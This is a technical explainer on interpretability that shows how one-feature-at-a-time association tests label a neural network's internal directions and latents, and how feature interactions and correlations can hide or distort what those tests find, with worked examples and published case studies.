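# One-feature-at-a-time association tests and feature interactions in explanations of a model's internal directions

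## Internal directions and what it means to explain one

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called the layer's activations. We write h(x) for the activations that an input x produces at one chosen layer. If the layer outputs 768 numbers, h(x) is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, often work with one direction in this space at a time. They measure how far each input's activations reach along the direction, then look for a description of the inputs whose activations reach furthest.

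A common way to find the description is to check the input's raw features one by one for an association with the direction's activity. A raw feature might be a blood pressure reading, a column of a table, or a word in a sentence. The check works well if each feature contributes separately, but it can fail when the direction depends on a combination, for instance on fever together with low blood pressure but on neither alone.

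### From activations to a score

An internal direction is a vector w in the activation space. The activation score of an input is the dot product s(x) = w · h(x), which is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of w. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a large projection means that the model is representing the input, at that layer, as strongly involving fur. In a language model every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation vector, so a score belongs to a particular position in the text.

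The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite the success of simple linear classifiers trained on activations as evidence for it. They also list counterexamples, such as concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. The score can be computed whether or not the hypothesis is true, because any vector w, even a random one, assigns a number to every input. One can therefore always ask which inputs get high numbers, but the hypothesis matters for whether the answer reveals a concept that the model actually uses.

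The simplest direction is a single neuron. Its w has a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros everywhere else, so the score is the neuron's activation. In the hidden layers of a network's feed-forward blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. No operation distinguishes them elsewhere in the network. Barez and colleagues report that even in those hidden layers, individual neurons often activate strongly for several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which has led researchers to consider other directions.

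Many internal directions come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activations h(x) with a few active units out of a very large number, then tries to reconstruct the activations from those units. Each unit, called a latent, has a direction w, but its score also depends on a learned constant b and a nonlinear function σ: s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b). In the original design, σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A later variant, JumpReLU, sets the score to zero unless the input to σ exceeds a learned threshold. Top-k autoencoders keep only the k largest values, so whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents.

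To find a concept vector, a researcher starts with a human concept, gathers examples with and without it, and finds the direction that best separates their activations. The standard example is the concept activation vectors that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. This method is post-hoc, as is explaining a neuron or a latent, because it is applied to a trained model without changing the model's weights. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, as in concept bottleneck models, which are designed to compute their answers from a fixed list of human concepts.

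The literature uses "feature" to mean a neuron, a direction or a latent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists all three usages and a fourth, a node in a circuit. A raw feature, by contrast, is an input variable of the model.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats neurons, directions, concept vectors and latents all as "units", meaning any scalar function of the network's inputs. It defines an input-based explanation as a human-understandable approximation of that function, one that describes which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. An explanation has to get both right. The paper's example is a hypothetical neuron that activates on pets, with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad, yet an evaluation that uses only the strongly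 activating pictures gives "animal" a perfect score.

Like s(x), a model's final output, such as a patient's predicted risk of death, is a scalar function of the inputs. A method built to explain outputs can therefore, in principle, also run on s(x). Whether it works as well there has to be tested.

### Main effects and interactions

The vocabulary for separate and joint contributions comes from agricultural experiments. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces it to R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates, who in the 1930s analysed trials that varied several treatments at once. Fisher argued for such trials because an experimenter usually has no grounds for assuming that one factor acts independently of the rest, and the same is true of someone studying the inside of a neural network.

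Take two raw features A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0), and write s(1,0) for the score when A is present and B is absent. A has two separate effects on the score: s(1,1) − s(0,1) when B is present, and s(1,0) − s(0,0) when B is absent. Yates defined the main effect of A as the average of the two. If they are equal, A contributes the same amount whatever B does, and the features act additively. Their difference measures the interaction:

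s(1,1) − s(1,0) − s(0,1) + s(0,0)

Epidemiologists call this quantity the interaction contrast. It is zero if and only if the two factors are additive (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*). Yates used half of it so that the main effects and the interaction would have equal precision, and so that one could recover the difference between any two cells by adding or subtracting these effects.

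A layer with two neurons is enough to show the possibilities. Let A and B be independent features, each present in half of all inputs, so that the four combinations are equally common. Let the neurons be h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1). The activations (h₁, h₂) are then (0, 0) when both features are absent, (1, 0) when exactly one is present, and (2, 1) when both are. Four directions in this space give the following scores.

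| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | Average (A+B)/2 | Exactly one (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Direction w** | | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0) | (1, −2) |
| **Interaction contrast** | | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The AND direction is the second neuron, and the average direction is half the first. OR and XOR mix the two neurons. All four scores are linear in the activations, but only the average is additive in the inputs. The other three are nonadditive because of the layer's ReLU. Without any nonlinearity between the inputs and the activations, the activations would be weighted sums of the inputs, perhaps with a constant added, and every direction would have a contrast of zero.

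A single contrast isn't enough to rule out interactions when there are more than two features or when features take many values. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the usual general definition, which is that a function contains an interaction among a set of features if it can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those features. For two features, this means the function can't be written as a sum of single-feature functions. Products of features meet this definition, but so do sin(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The ReLU example comes from *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), which checks for an interaction by comparing four corner points. The result depends on which corners are used. With inputs of 0 and 1, the ReLU of the sum is just the sum, so the contrast is zero, as for the first neuron above. With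 inputs of −1 and +1, the contrast is 2.

Functional ANOVA, a decomposition from statistics, splits a whole function in this manner into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction term for each group of features. For the AND direction, let a be +1 when A is present and −1 when it is absent, and define b likewise. Then

s = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4

and each of the last three terms accounts for a third of the variance of the score. The variance splits so neatly because A and B are independent. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show how much otherwise depends on what one does with the features left out of a term. One can average over them, as here. One can also set them to a baseline, a fixed reference value that stands for absence. With a baseline of 0, the main effect of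 A on the AND direction vanishes, since A alone does nothing, and the whole score at (1,1) belongs to the interaction. A third option averages over the values that the omitted features tend to take given the others. With correlated features, this can produce an interaction term even for a purely linear function. "The main effect of A" is therefore incomplete until one names the convention.

Interactions also depend on the scale of the score. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a multiplicative contrast alongside the additive one, s(1,1) × s(0,0) divided by s(1,0) × s(0,1), which equals 1 when there is no interaction on that scale. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 4 have an additive contrast of +1 but no multiplicative interaction. This matters for latents because the function σ changes the scale. Suppose a latent reads the average direction from the table and has a JumpReLU threshold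 of 0.75. Its inner projection is additive, but the latent is active only when both features are present, with a score of 1, so it computes A AND B. Anyone explaining a latent has to decide whether to explain the projection or the activation after the threshold, since the two can need different explanations.

"Synergy" has two meanings in this context. Hu and colleagues follow epidemiological usage and call a positive contrast synergy and a negative one antagonism. In information theory, synergy is information that features carry together but none carries alone, and this is the meaning that matters for explaining directions. The XOR direction has the most negative contrast in the table, yet it is a textbook case of synergy in the information-theoretic sense.

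### Interactions among latents are a different matter

Much recent work on "feature interactions" in language models takes as given the lat activations that an explanation of a direction would account for, and studies how the latents combine afterwards. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds activations from products of two or three latents as well as from a plain sum, so that "star" and "coffee" together can yield something for "Starbucks" that neither contributes alone. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) remove latents' contributions in various combinations and record the effect on the model's output. Their SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation in that effect that a sum of individual latent effects does not explain. It was often small, but adding terms for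 pairs of latents improved the predicted ranking of combinations in all 18 of their main settings. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much the weaker latents add to the strongest one at each neuron in crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that rebuild several layers from one set of latents. For two latents, Ma and colleagues use the same four-term contrast that is used for two inputs, with latents kept or removed instead of inputs present or absent. Even so, findings about interactions between latents do not transfer to interactions between inputs, or the reverse. A latent that computes XOR of two words may feed into the reconstruction in a strictly additive way, and two latents that are each additive in the words may interact strongly in the model's later computation.

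### The vocabulary of testing

In practice, researchers have only a sample of inputs with their scores, not the exact table for a direction. A marginal association test uses the sample to judge whether one raw feature, taken alone, is related to the score. It produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the feature and the score were actually unrelated. A small p-value, conventionally below 0.05, counts as a finding.

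With many raw features and many directions, some p-values will be small by chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates that 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive if no real associations exist. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding across the whole set of tests. A procedure that holds this rate at 5% has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false findings. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that this guarantee does not apply conditionally on having found something. When no real association exists, any finding is false, however strict the procedure. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported. Controlling it is less strict, which suits a search through thousands of candidates where a few errors are tolerable.

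Tests also need a measure of association. Correlation captures straight-line relations, while mutual information captures any kind. Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses a normalised version to match neurons with medical diagnoses. For the AND direction in the table, fully describing the score takes 0.81 bits per input. Knowing A provides 0.31 of those bits, and then learning B provides the other 0.5.

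## How one-feature-at-a-time tests label a direction

To test features one at a time, a researcher first builds a table with a row for each input, a column for each raw feature, and a column for the activation score. For each feature separately, they compute a statistic that measures its association with the score and compare it with the values it would take by chance, using a stricter threshold when they test more features. The features that pass become the label. Published studies vary in how many of these steps they carry out.

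### Choosing a statistic

Several statistics are in common use, and they put the same association on different scales. The AND direction, which is active only when A and B are both present, gives these values for feature A:

| Statistic | What it measures | Feature A | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average score with the feature minus average score without it | 0.5 | 0 |
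| Correlation | How closely the score follows a straight line in the feature | 0.58 | 0 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random input with the feature outscores a random input without it, with ties counting half | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | Bits that the feature provides about the score | 0.31 | 0 |

The Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic is a rescaled AUROC. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so a few very large activations can't dominate the result. For features with many values, Spearman correlation also prevents this by correlating ranks instead of raw numbers.

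Testing averages instead of single events can change the label. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that uses pulses of light in the Antarctic ice to work out where neutrinos came from. The average activation of latent 973 rose steadily with the total light in an event, with a trend score of 0.92 out of 1. Across single events, however, its rank correlation with total light was only 0.05. Its AUROC for telling the brightest fifth of events from the dimmest fifth was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Averaging had removed the scatter between events, so the researchers declined to call it a brightness latent.

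### Allowing for chance

An estimate of mutual information from a finite sample is usually above zero even when the feature and the score are unrelated. The researcher therefore needs a null distribution, the spread of values that the statistic takes when there is no association. A permutation test produces one by shuffling the scores among the rows, which breaks any link between feature and score but leaves the values of both intact. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a statistic at least as large as the real one. The test assumes only that every ordering of the rows is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Repeated visits by one patient, or words from one sentence, violate that assumption unless the shuffling keeps them together.

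Testing many features can produce many false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of searching one autoencoder's 32,000 latents for a relation to sentiment. At a threshold of 0.05, about 1,600 latents would pass even if none were related to sentiment. The same holds for 32,000 raw features tested against one direction.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which controls the family-wise error rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k results. For a max-statistic correction, the researcher records the largest statistic in the whole search for each shuffle, and counts a result from the unshuffled data as significant only if it exceeds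 95% of those maxima.

### From a list of features to a label

In single-cell biology, researchers often check raw features directly against internal directions. The raw features are the activity levels of thousands of genes in a cell, which a model compresses into the activations of a small number of neurons. *scCCVGBen for benchmarking of single-cell representation learning* correlates every gene with every one of these neurons. A neuron gets a label only if some gene correlates more strongly with it than with any other neuron, and that correlation is above 0.25 in absolute value. The label is then the gene with the highest correlation. A fixed cutoff is not a significance test because it ignores the number of cells. A correlation of 0.25 is overwhelming evidence of an association in 3,000 cells but weak evidence in 50.

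A single gene describes a neuron only partially, so biologists usually also look for what the top genes have in common. The Gene Ontology catalogues genes by biological process. A hypergeometric test gives the probability that a random list of genes would overlap a given process at least as much as the observed list does. *GAHIB* runs this test on the 100 genes most correlated with each neuron, applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and gets labels such as immune response, neuron development and cell division.

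The hypergeometric test has a different null hypothesis from the association tests before it. It tests the overlap between a gene list and a catalogue, and assumes that the listed genes are associated with the neuron. Genes in the same process also tend to have correlated expression, so a neuron that depends on only one of them will correlate with the others, and the whole process will look enriched.

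Researchers label sparse autoencoder latents in a similar way. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models that process a cell gene by gene. For each latent, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and looked for overlaps with five databases at a 5% false discovery rate. For example, he labeled a latent whose top genes included CDK1 and CDC20 as a cell-division latent. Of Geneformer's 82,525 active latents, 52.4% received at least one label, compared with 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. The rest may respond to something that the databases don't cover or that a list of top genes can't express. In both models, a latent's activation at one gene can depend on the other genes in the cell, and the averaging removes that dependence.

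For each latent, Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, compared the 1% of cells with the highest activation to up to 1,000 cells with none. She tested which genes differed between the groups in the expression levels that the model predicted, and kept every Gene Ontology term with a p-value below 0.01. This labelled 82% of the active latents in a bone marrow model, but labelled latents had an average of 95.5 terms each, and some had 482, so someone still has to decide what each latent represents.

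A label can also imply more than the evidence supports. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) counted which codes each latent was active on in a model that processes coded health records. For one latent, a high reading of troponin, a marker of heart damage, accounted for 30% of the activations. High white-cell counts (leukocytosis) and electrolyte treatment were the next most common. They named the latent "elevated troponin with leukocytosis", which describes a combination, but the code counts would look much the same for a latent that responded to either finding without the other. Only 21% of latents reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, and they advise treating single latents as illustrations.

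### ConceptTracer

Knauer and colleagues built their tool ConceptTracer around a full set of significance tests. They applied it to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions on tables it was not trained on. The data came from emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, with 64 input features covering patient history, demographics, vital signs, complaints and existing illnesses. The four tasks were to predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two, and admission. Balancing the outcomes left between 352 and 7,512 training rows per task.

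The researchers took 192 activations from each of TabPFN's 24 layers, or 4,608 neurons in all. They paired these with diagnostic codes from the International Classification of Diseases at three levels of detail, for example from signs and symptoms to shock to cardiogenic shock. Dropping codes with fewer than 100 cases left 660 codes and about three million neuron–code pairs.

Each pair gets two measurements. Saliency is the normalised mutual information between the neuron's activation and the code, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total saliency that belongs to that code:

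selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ_c saliency(i, c)

A neuron with a saliency of 0.2 for heart failure, and saliencies that sum to 0.5 across all codes, has a selectivity of 0.4 for heart failure. Selectivity depends on the number of codes in the sum. A neuron equally related to every code has a selectivity of about 0.04 for each code on a list of 24 and 0.003 on a list of 354, so selectivities from the two lists are not comparable.

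For the null distribution, the researchers shuffle whole sets of codes among patients. This keeps related codes together, so any patient with the code for cardiogenic shock after the shuffle also has the code for shock. A max-statistic correction accounts for the search over pairs and needs far less computation than Bonferroni. A permutation test with n shuffles can't produce a p-value much below 1/n, so Bonferroni over three million pairs would need about 60 million shuffles, whereas the maxima from a thousand shuffles are enough to set a 5% threshold. A final Bonferroni step combines the p-values for saliency and selectivity.

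An earlier version of the method shows how much the results depend on the null distribution. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) derived this distribution mathematically, assuming that the scores of different neurons and codes were independent. It measured saliency by rank, so the best of the 2,304 neurons had a p-value of 1/2,304. The correction multiplied this by the number of measures (two), the number of neurons (2,304) and the number of codes. The result was always greater than 1, so no neuron could be significant for its saliency. One neuron with the highest possible saliency had a corrected p-value of 1.00. The paper acknowledged that selectivity effectively decided every result, and that the independence assumption ignored the structure of both the network and the codes.

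With the permutation null, fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective. The strongest pairs included neurons related to cancers, obesity, circulatory disease, heart failure, depressive episodes and mental disorders in general. Neuron 162 in layer 0 responded to "other disorders of fluid, electrolyte, and acid-base balance". Its saliency was 0.12 lower for volume depletion, although one input column covers both diagnoses. Knauer and colleagues interpret this as the network distinguishing between diagnoses within a composite column. That column alone can't separate the two, so the neuron's activation may depend on other columns, or one diagnosis may follow the column more closely. Neuron 145 in layer 22 responded to circulatory disease as a whole. Among patients with such a disease, the four input columns with the most mutual information with its activation included arrhythmia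 and hypertension.

The significance tests apply to the diagnostic codes, which are not inputs to TabPFN, and the method only ranks the raw columns afterwards. A neuron associated with heart failure could therefore depend on the 64 columns in almost any way, separately or jointly. In the earlier study, the top three columns for one neuron were recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and triage severity, and Knauer and Rodner suggested that the neuron might encode signs of a chest injury from a transport accident. That interpretation requires the columns to act together, but they had ranked each column separately by its own mutual information. As future work, Knauer and colleagues propose partial information decomposition, which would split the association between neurons and concepts into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

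### Held-out data and matched controls

In their neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues instead guard against chance findings by setting minimum effect sizes in advance and checking each finding on new data. This suits a sample of tens of thousands of events, where even a trivial association is statistically significant. Their concepts summarise the raw pulses. For example, an event is "clean" if auxiliary pulses make up under 5% of its pulses and carry under 5% of its light. Auxiliary pulses are those the detector did not fully digitise, and they are more likely to be noise.

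The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 1,024 latents on about 70,000 events. A primary candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and had to pass a set of matched controls. These controls compare events that have the concept with events that lack it but are similar in pulse count, total light, non-auxiliary pulse count and true direction. If a latent seems to detect clean events only because clean events are brighter, its AUROC falls to about 0.5 once the brightness is equal. The discovery data gave these results for five of the latents:

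| Latent | Concept | Events on which active | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Enrichment in top 1% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 13.9% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 15.4× | Primary |
| 1006 | Clean | 8.7% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 14.9× | Secondary |
| 946 | Clean | 1.4% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 15.2× | Rejected |
| 195 | Auxiliary-dominated | 49.3% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 7.1× | Primary |
| 261 | Auxiliary-dominated | 2.4% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 19.0× | Rejected |

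Enrichment is how many times more common the concept is among the top 1% of activations than in the data overall. By this measure, latent 946 is as good as latent 640. But latent 946 is inactive on nearly all events, including most of the clean ones, and does no better than chance after matching. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would have confidently mislabeled it.

On about 60,000 new events, with no further selection or tuning, latent 640 had an AUROC of 0.91 and latent 195 had 0.84. Matching lowered latent 640's AUROC to 0.79, so part of its association had come from the other variables. Matching could not control for the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because auxiliary-dominated events differ so much from clean ones in that number that the researchers found no usable pairs.

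They also tested brightness among clean events only. Latent 640 separated the bright ones from the dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82, and they renamed it a "bright-clean" latent. Unlike a marginal test, this test holds cleanliness fixed, but it doesn't establish an interaction, because a latent that simply added brightness to cleanliness would also separate bright clean events from dim ones.

Finally, the researchers repeated the analysis on four separately trained autoencoders. All four contained a counterpart of latent 640, which passed every control in three of them. The auxiliary latent passed in only one. Deleting latent 640 hardly changed the predicted neutrino directions, so even a latent that passes every control may be of no use to the model.

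An association can survive correction and still fail a held-out check. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev et al., 2026) used a similar screen to explain why some types of model perform better on some datasets, not to explain internal directions. From hundreds of dataset properties, two associations survived Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a stability check, both with a Spearman correlation of −0.51 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Only one of them improved predictions for datasets left out of the fit.

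### Why researchers use these tests

Testing features one at a time takes little computation, because the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of features. In *Autoencoder techniques for survival analysis on renal cell carcinoma*, Sanz Ilundain, Hernández-Lorenzo and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to link autoencoders' internal variables to genes, with data on 2,403 genes from 726 kidney cancer patients. That takes 2,403 comparisons per internal variable. Testing every pair of genes would take nearly 2.9 million, and a Bonferroni threshold would fall from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁸. With 726 patients, many real effects would be too weak to pass the stricter threshold.

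A researcher can also run the tests on saved activations, without the model's weights and without training a second model. Knauer and Rodner argue that this is an advantage over sparse autoencoders and sparse probes (small predictive models that use only a few neurons). They found that their simple search scored higher than the probes on saliency and selectivity. The comparison is not quite fair, since an exhaustive search can't score lower than another method on the measures it maximises, but it does show that the probes missed neurons that a simple search can find.

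These tests also have a clear error guarantee. If the rows are exchangeable, a permutation test is valid however complicated the function that produced the scores. A feature's association with the score still holds when the direction contains interactions, although it may describe the direction only partly. The results are easy to understand. Sanz Ilundain and colleagues reported that their models identified the genes LRP2 and ACE2 as relevant to the cancer, which a specialist can check against what is known about the disease.

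For some directions, a single-feature label is also close to complete. If the score is additive and the features are independent, testing one feature at a time can find every feature that matters, given enough data. In the health-record model, Sainsbury and colleagues found that 45.7% of latents at the input layer were active on just one type of code, so naming that code describes almost fully when they are active. By layer 6, only 0.5% of latents were active on just one type, and the average latent was active on about 30.

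## How a joint effect disappears from single-feature tests

When features interact, a single-feature test can miss a feature, or detect it but misrepresent its effect. Both failures happen because the test averages over the other features.

Take two independent binary features, A and B, with B present in a share q of the inputs. Write E[s | A=1] for the average score among inputs that contain A. A test on A estimates this difference:

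E[s | A=1] − E[s | A=0] = (1 − q) × [s(1,0) − s(0,0)] + q × [s(1,1) − s(0,1)]

The first bracket is the effect of A when B is absent, and the second is the effect of A when B is present. The test measures only their weighted average, so two equal effects can give the same result as one large effect and one zero effect, and two effects with opposite signs can cancel.

### When the effects cancel

The XOR direction scores 1 when exactly one of A and B is present and 0 otherwise, so A and B together determine the score exactly. Adding A raises the score by 1 if B is absent and lowers it by 1 if B is present. If B is present in half the inputs, these two effects average to zero, so half the inputs with A score 1, as do half the inputs without it. If A is also present in half the inputs, the effects of adding B average to zero too.

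More data doesn't help, because the estimated difference approaches zero as the sample grows. At the 0.05 level, A still tests as significant about 5% of the time, the same rate as for a feature unrelated to the direction.

In the two-neuron layer that produced this direction, the effects of A on the two neurons cancel in the XOR score, which is h₁ − 2h₂. Adding A raises h₁ by 1 on average and h₂ by 0.5, so the average change in the score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Someone who tested the neurons separately would find that both are associated with A.

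In any layer, the mean difference along a direction w is the dot product of w with the difference in mean activations, so any w perpendicular to that difference has no mean association with the feature. If a layer has 768 activations and the table has 64 binary features, the directions with no mean difference for any of the features form a space of at least 704 dimensions. If the features are independent and fully determine the activations, any variation in the score along such a direction comes from interactions alone. A random direction would almost never lie exactly in this space, but one close to it will have associations too weak to find in a modest sample.

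Features with many values can cancel in the same way. *Variable Screening via Conditional Martingale Difference Divergence* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that is the product of two independent variables, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ has a mean of zero. Among inputs with X₁ = 3, the score averages 3 × 0 = 0. It also averages zero at every other value of X₁, so there is no difference in means for a test to detect.

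A different statistic can help here, because the spread of the scores does change with X₁. The scores are all near zero when X₁ is near zero and range widely when X₁ is 3. If both variables follow a standard normal distribution, the correlation between X₁² and s² is 0.5. Mutual information would detect this dependence, given enough data. The average activation, at a given X₁, of a latent that applies a ReLU to the product would also reveal it, since that average is proportional to the absolute value of X₁. The ordinary correlation between X₁ and this latent is still zero.

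If a score is binary and its mean is the same with and without A, no statistic computed from A and the score alone can detect an association between them. The distribution of a binary score depends only on the probability of a 1, which is also its mean, so equal means make A and the score independent. Their mutual information is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. The XOR direction is an example. A researcher can also create the problem by recording only whether a latent is active. The ReLU latent above is active when X₁ and X₂ have the same sign, which happens half the time whatever the value of X₁, so this record loses the association between X₁ and the latent's average activation.

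Testing every pair of features would expose XOR, but not three-way parity, where the score is 1 when an odd number of A, B and C are present. With balanced, independent features, knowing A and B doesn't help predict the score, because C flips it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves that averaging over any one of the three inputs leaves a constant ½. Every single-feature and pairwise term is therefore zero, and the whole signal is in the three-way term. Likewise, no test that uses fewer than k of the features can detect parity over all k. A table of 64 features has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so the search soon takes a lot of computation. Methods that divide a score among features can also miss the interaction. With absence as the baseline, for example, the Shapley values of A and B for XOR are both zero when both features are present.

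### Why AND, OR and an average get the same label

Cancellation makes the test miss a feature. More often, the test detects both features but cannot show how they combine. With q = 0.5, the mean difference for A is 0.5 for AND, for OR and for the average of the two features. AND and OR also give the same correlation, AUROC and mutual information, because exchanging "present" with "absent" and 1 with 0 turns AND into OR.

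The average direction differs from AND on some of these measures. Its correlation with A is 0.71, compared with 0.58 for AND, and its mutual information with A is 0.5 bits, compared with 0.31. But noise from other features would lower both of the average direction's figures, so a correlation of 0.58 is no evidence for AND.

AND and OR do have different overall levels. The AND score averages 0.25 and the OR score 0.75. An attentive researcher might notice that the AND score is always 0 without A, while the OR score is always 1 with it. Tests of association discard the level, however, and adding a constant to the scores is enough to make the averages match as well:

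| A | B | AND + 0.25 | Average | OR − 0.25 | A fourth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| **Mean with A** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Mean without A** | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The means for B are the same. The four columns differ only by multiples of the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1, which averages to zero over B for either value of A and over A for either value of B. Adding any multiple of this pattern to a score therefore leaves every marginal mean unchanged. In the fourth column, adding A to an input that lacks B lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, although A is positively associated with the score overall.

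If a label such as "elevated troponin with leukocytosis", from the health-record study, rests on single-feature evidence, it could therefore stand for AND, OR or an average. Distinguishing these requires comparing the scores for all four combinations of the two findings being present or absent.

When two features differ in frequency, the test can also miss one of them. Suppose a direction computes the AND of fever and low blood pressure, which occur independently in 50% and 5% of patients. The mean difference for each feature equals the frequency of the other, so it is 0.5 for low blood pressure and only 0.05 for fever. In a small sample, the test may detect only low blood pressure, even though the direction is never active without fever.

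### Imbalance leaves a trace

For XOR, the formula at the start of this section gives a mean difference for A of 1 − 2q, which is zero only if B is present in exactly half of the inputs. When the fraction is close to one half but not equal to it, the difference is small, and a test may need a great deal of data to detect it.

If A is balanced, the sample needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

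n ≈ 7.84 / (1 − 2q)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal quantiles for the significance level and the power. At q = 0.45 the mean difference is 0.1 and the test needs about 784 inputs. At q = 0.49 the difference is 0.02 and the test needs about 19,600. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 raw features raises these numbers to about 2,400 and 60,000.

How much of the joint effect appears in a test of A alone depends on how far B's frequency is from 50%, and vice versa. If A occurs 50% of the time and B 45%, A has a mean difference of 0.1 and B has none. A large enough study would label the direction "A", and more data would only make that label look more certain.

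Higher-order parity is even harder to detect because the imbalances multiply. For three-way parity, the size of the mean difference for A is |(1 − 2q)(1 − 2r)|, where r is the frequency of C. If B and C each occur in 45% of inputs, this is 0.01, and the test needs about 78,400 inputs.

Single-feature tests can detect an XOR more easily when the features are rare. If B is present in 1% of inputs, the mean difference for A is 0.98, and a handful of examples would reveal it. Most words are absent from most sentences, so a direction that computed the XOR of two words would usually show a strong association with both. But so few inputs would contain both words that XOR would be nearly indistinguishable from OR. The main risk with rare features is therefore misdescribing an XOR, rather than missing it as with balanced features.

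### Correlation can hide an effect or invent one

So far A and B have been independent. Correlation between features can erase an association even if the score is perfectly additive. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, work through a case with two binary features that usually agree:

| X₁ | X₂ | Share of inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
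| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 2 |

The interaction contrast is 2 − 5 + 3 + 0 = 0, and the score is 5X₁ − 3X₂. The average score is 1 whether X₂ is present or absent, because 80% of inputs with X₂ also have X₁, compared with 20% of the others. That difference of 60 percentage points, times the coefficient of 5, adds 3 to the average and offsets the −3 that X₂ contributes. Here a main effect has disappeared, so a missing association is not in itself a sign of an interaction.

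In this example, the cancellation affects only the means. Scores of −3 and 2 occur only with X₂, and scores of 0 and 5 only without it, so the score determines X₂ and their mutual information is one bit. Noise in the score would weaken this relationship, but a researcher using mutual information might still find a feature that a comparison of means cannot detect.

The same correlation can produce a false label. If the score equals X₁, its average is 0.8 with X₂ and 0.2 without it, even though changing X₂ doesn't affect the score. Fröhlich and colleagues address both problems by giving more weight to inputs with unusual combinations of features, until the feature under test is independent of the others. In the worked case, this weighting gives the correct mean difference for X₂, −3. They note that it can't help with balanced XOR, whose features are already independent.

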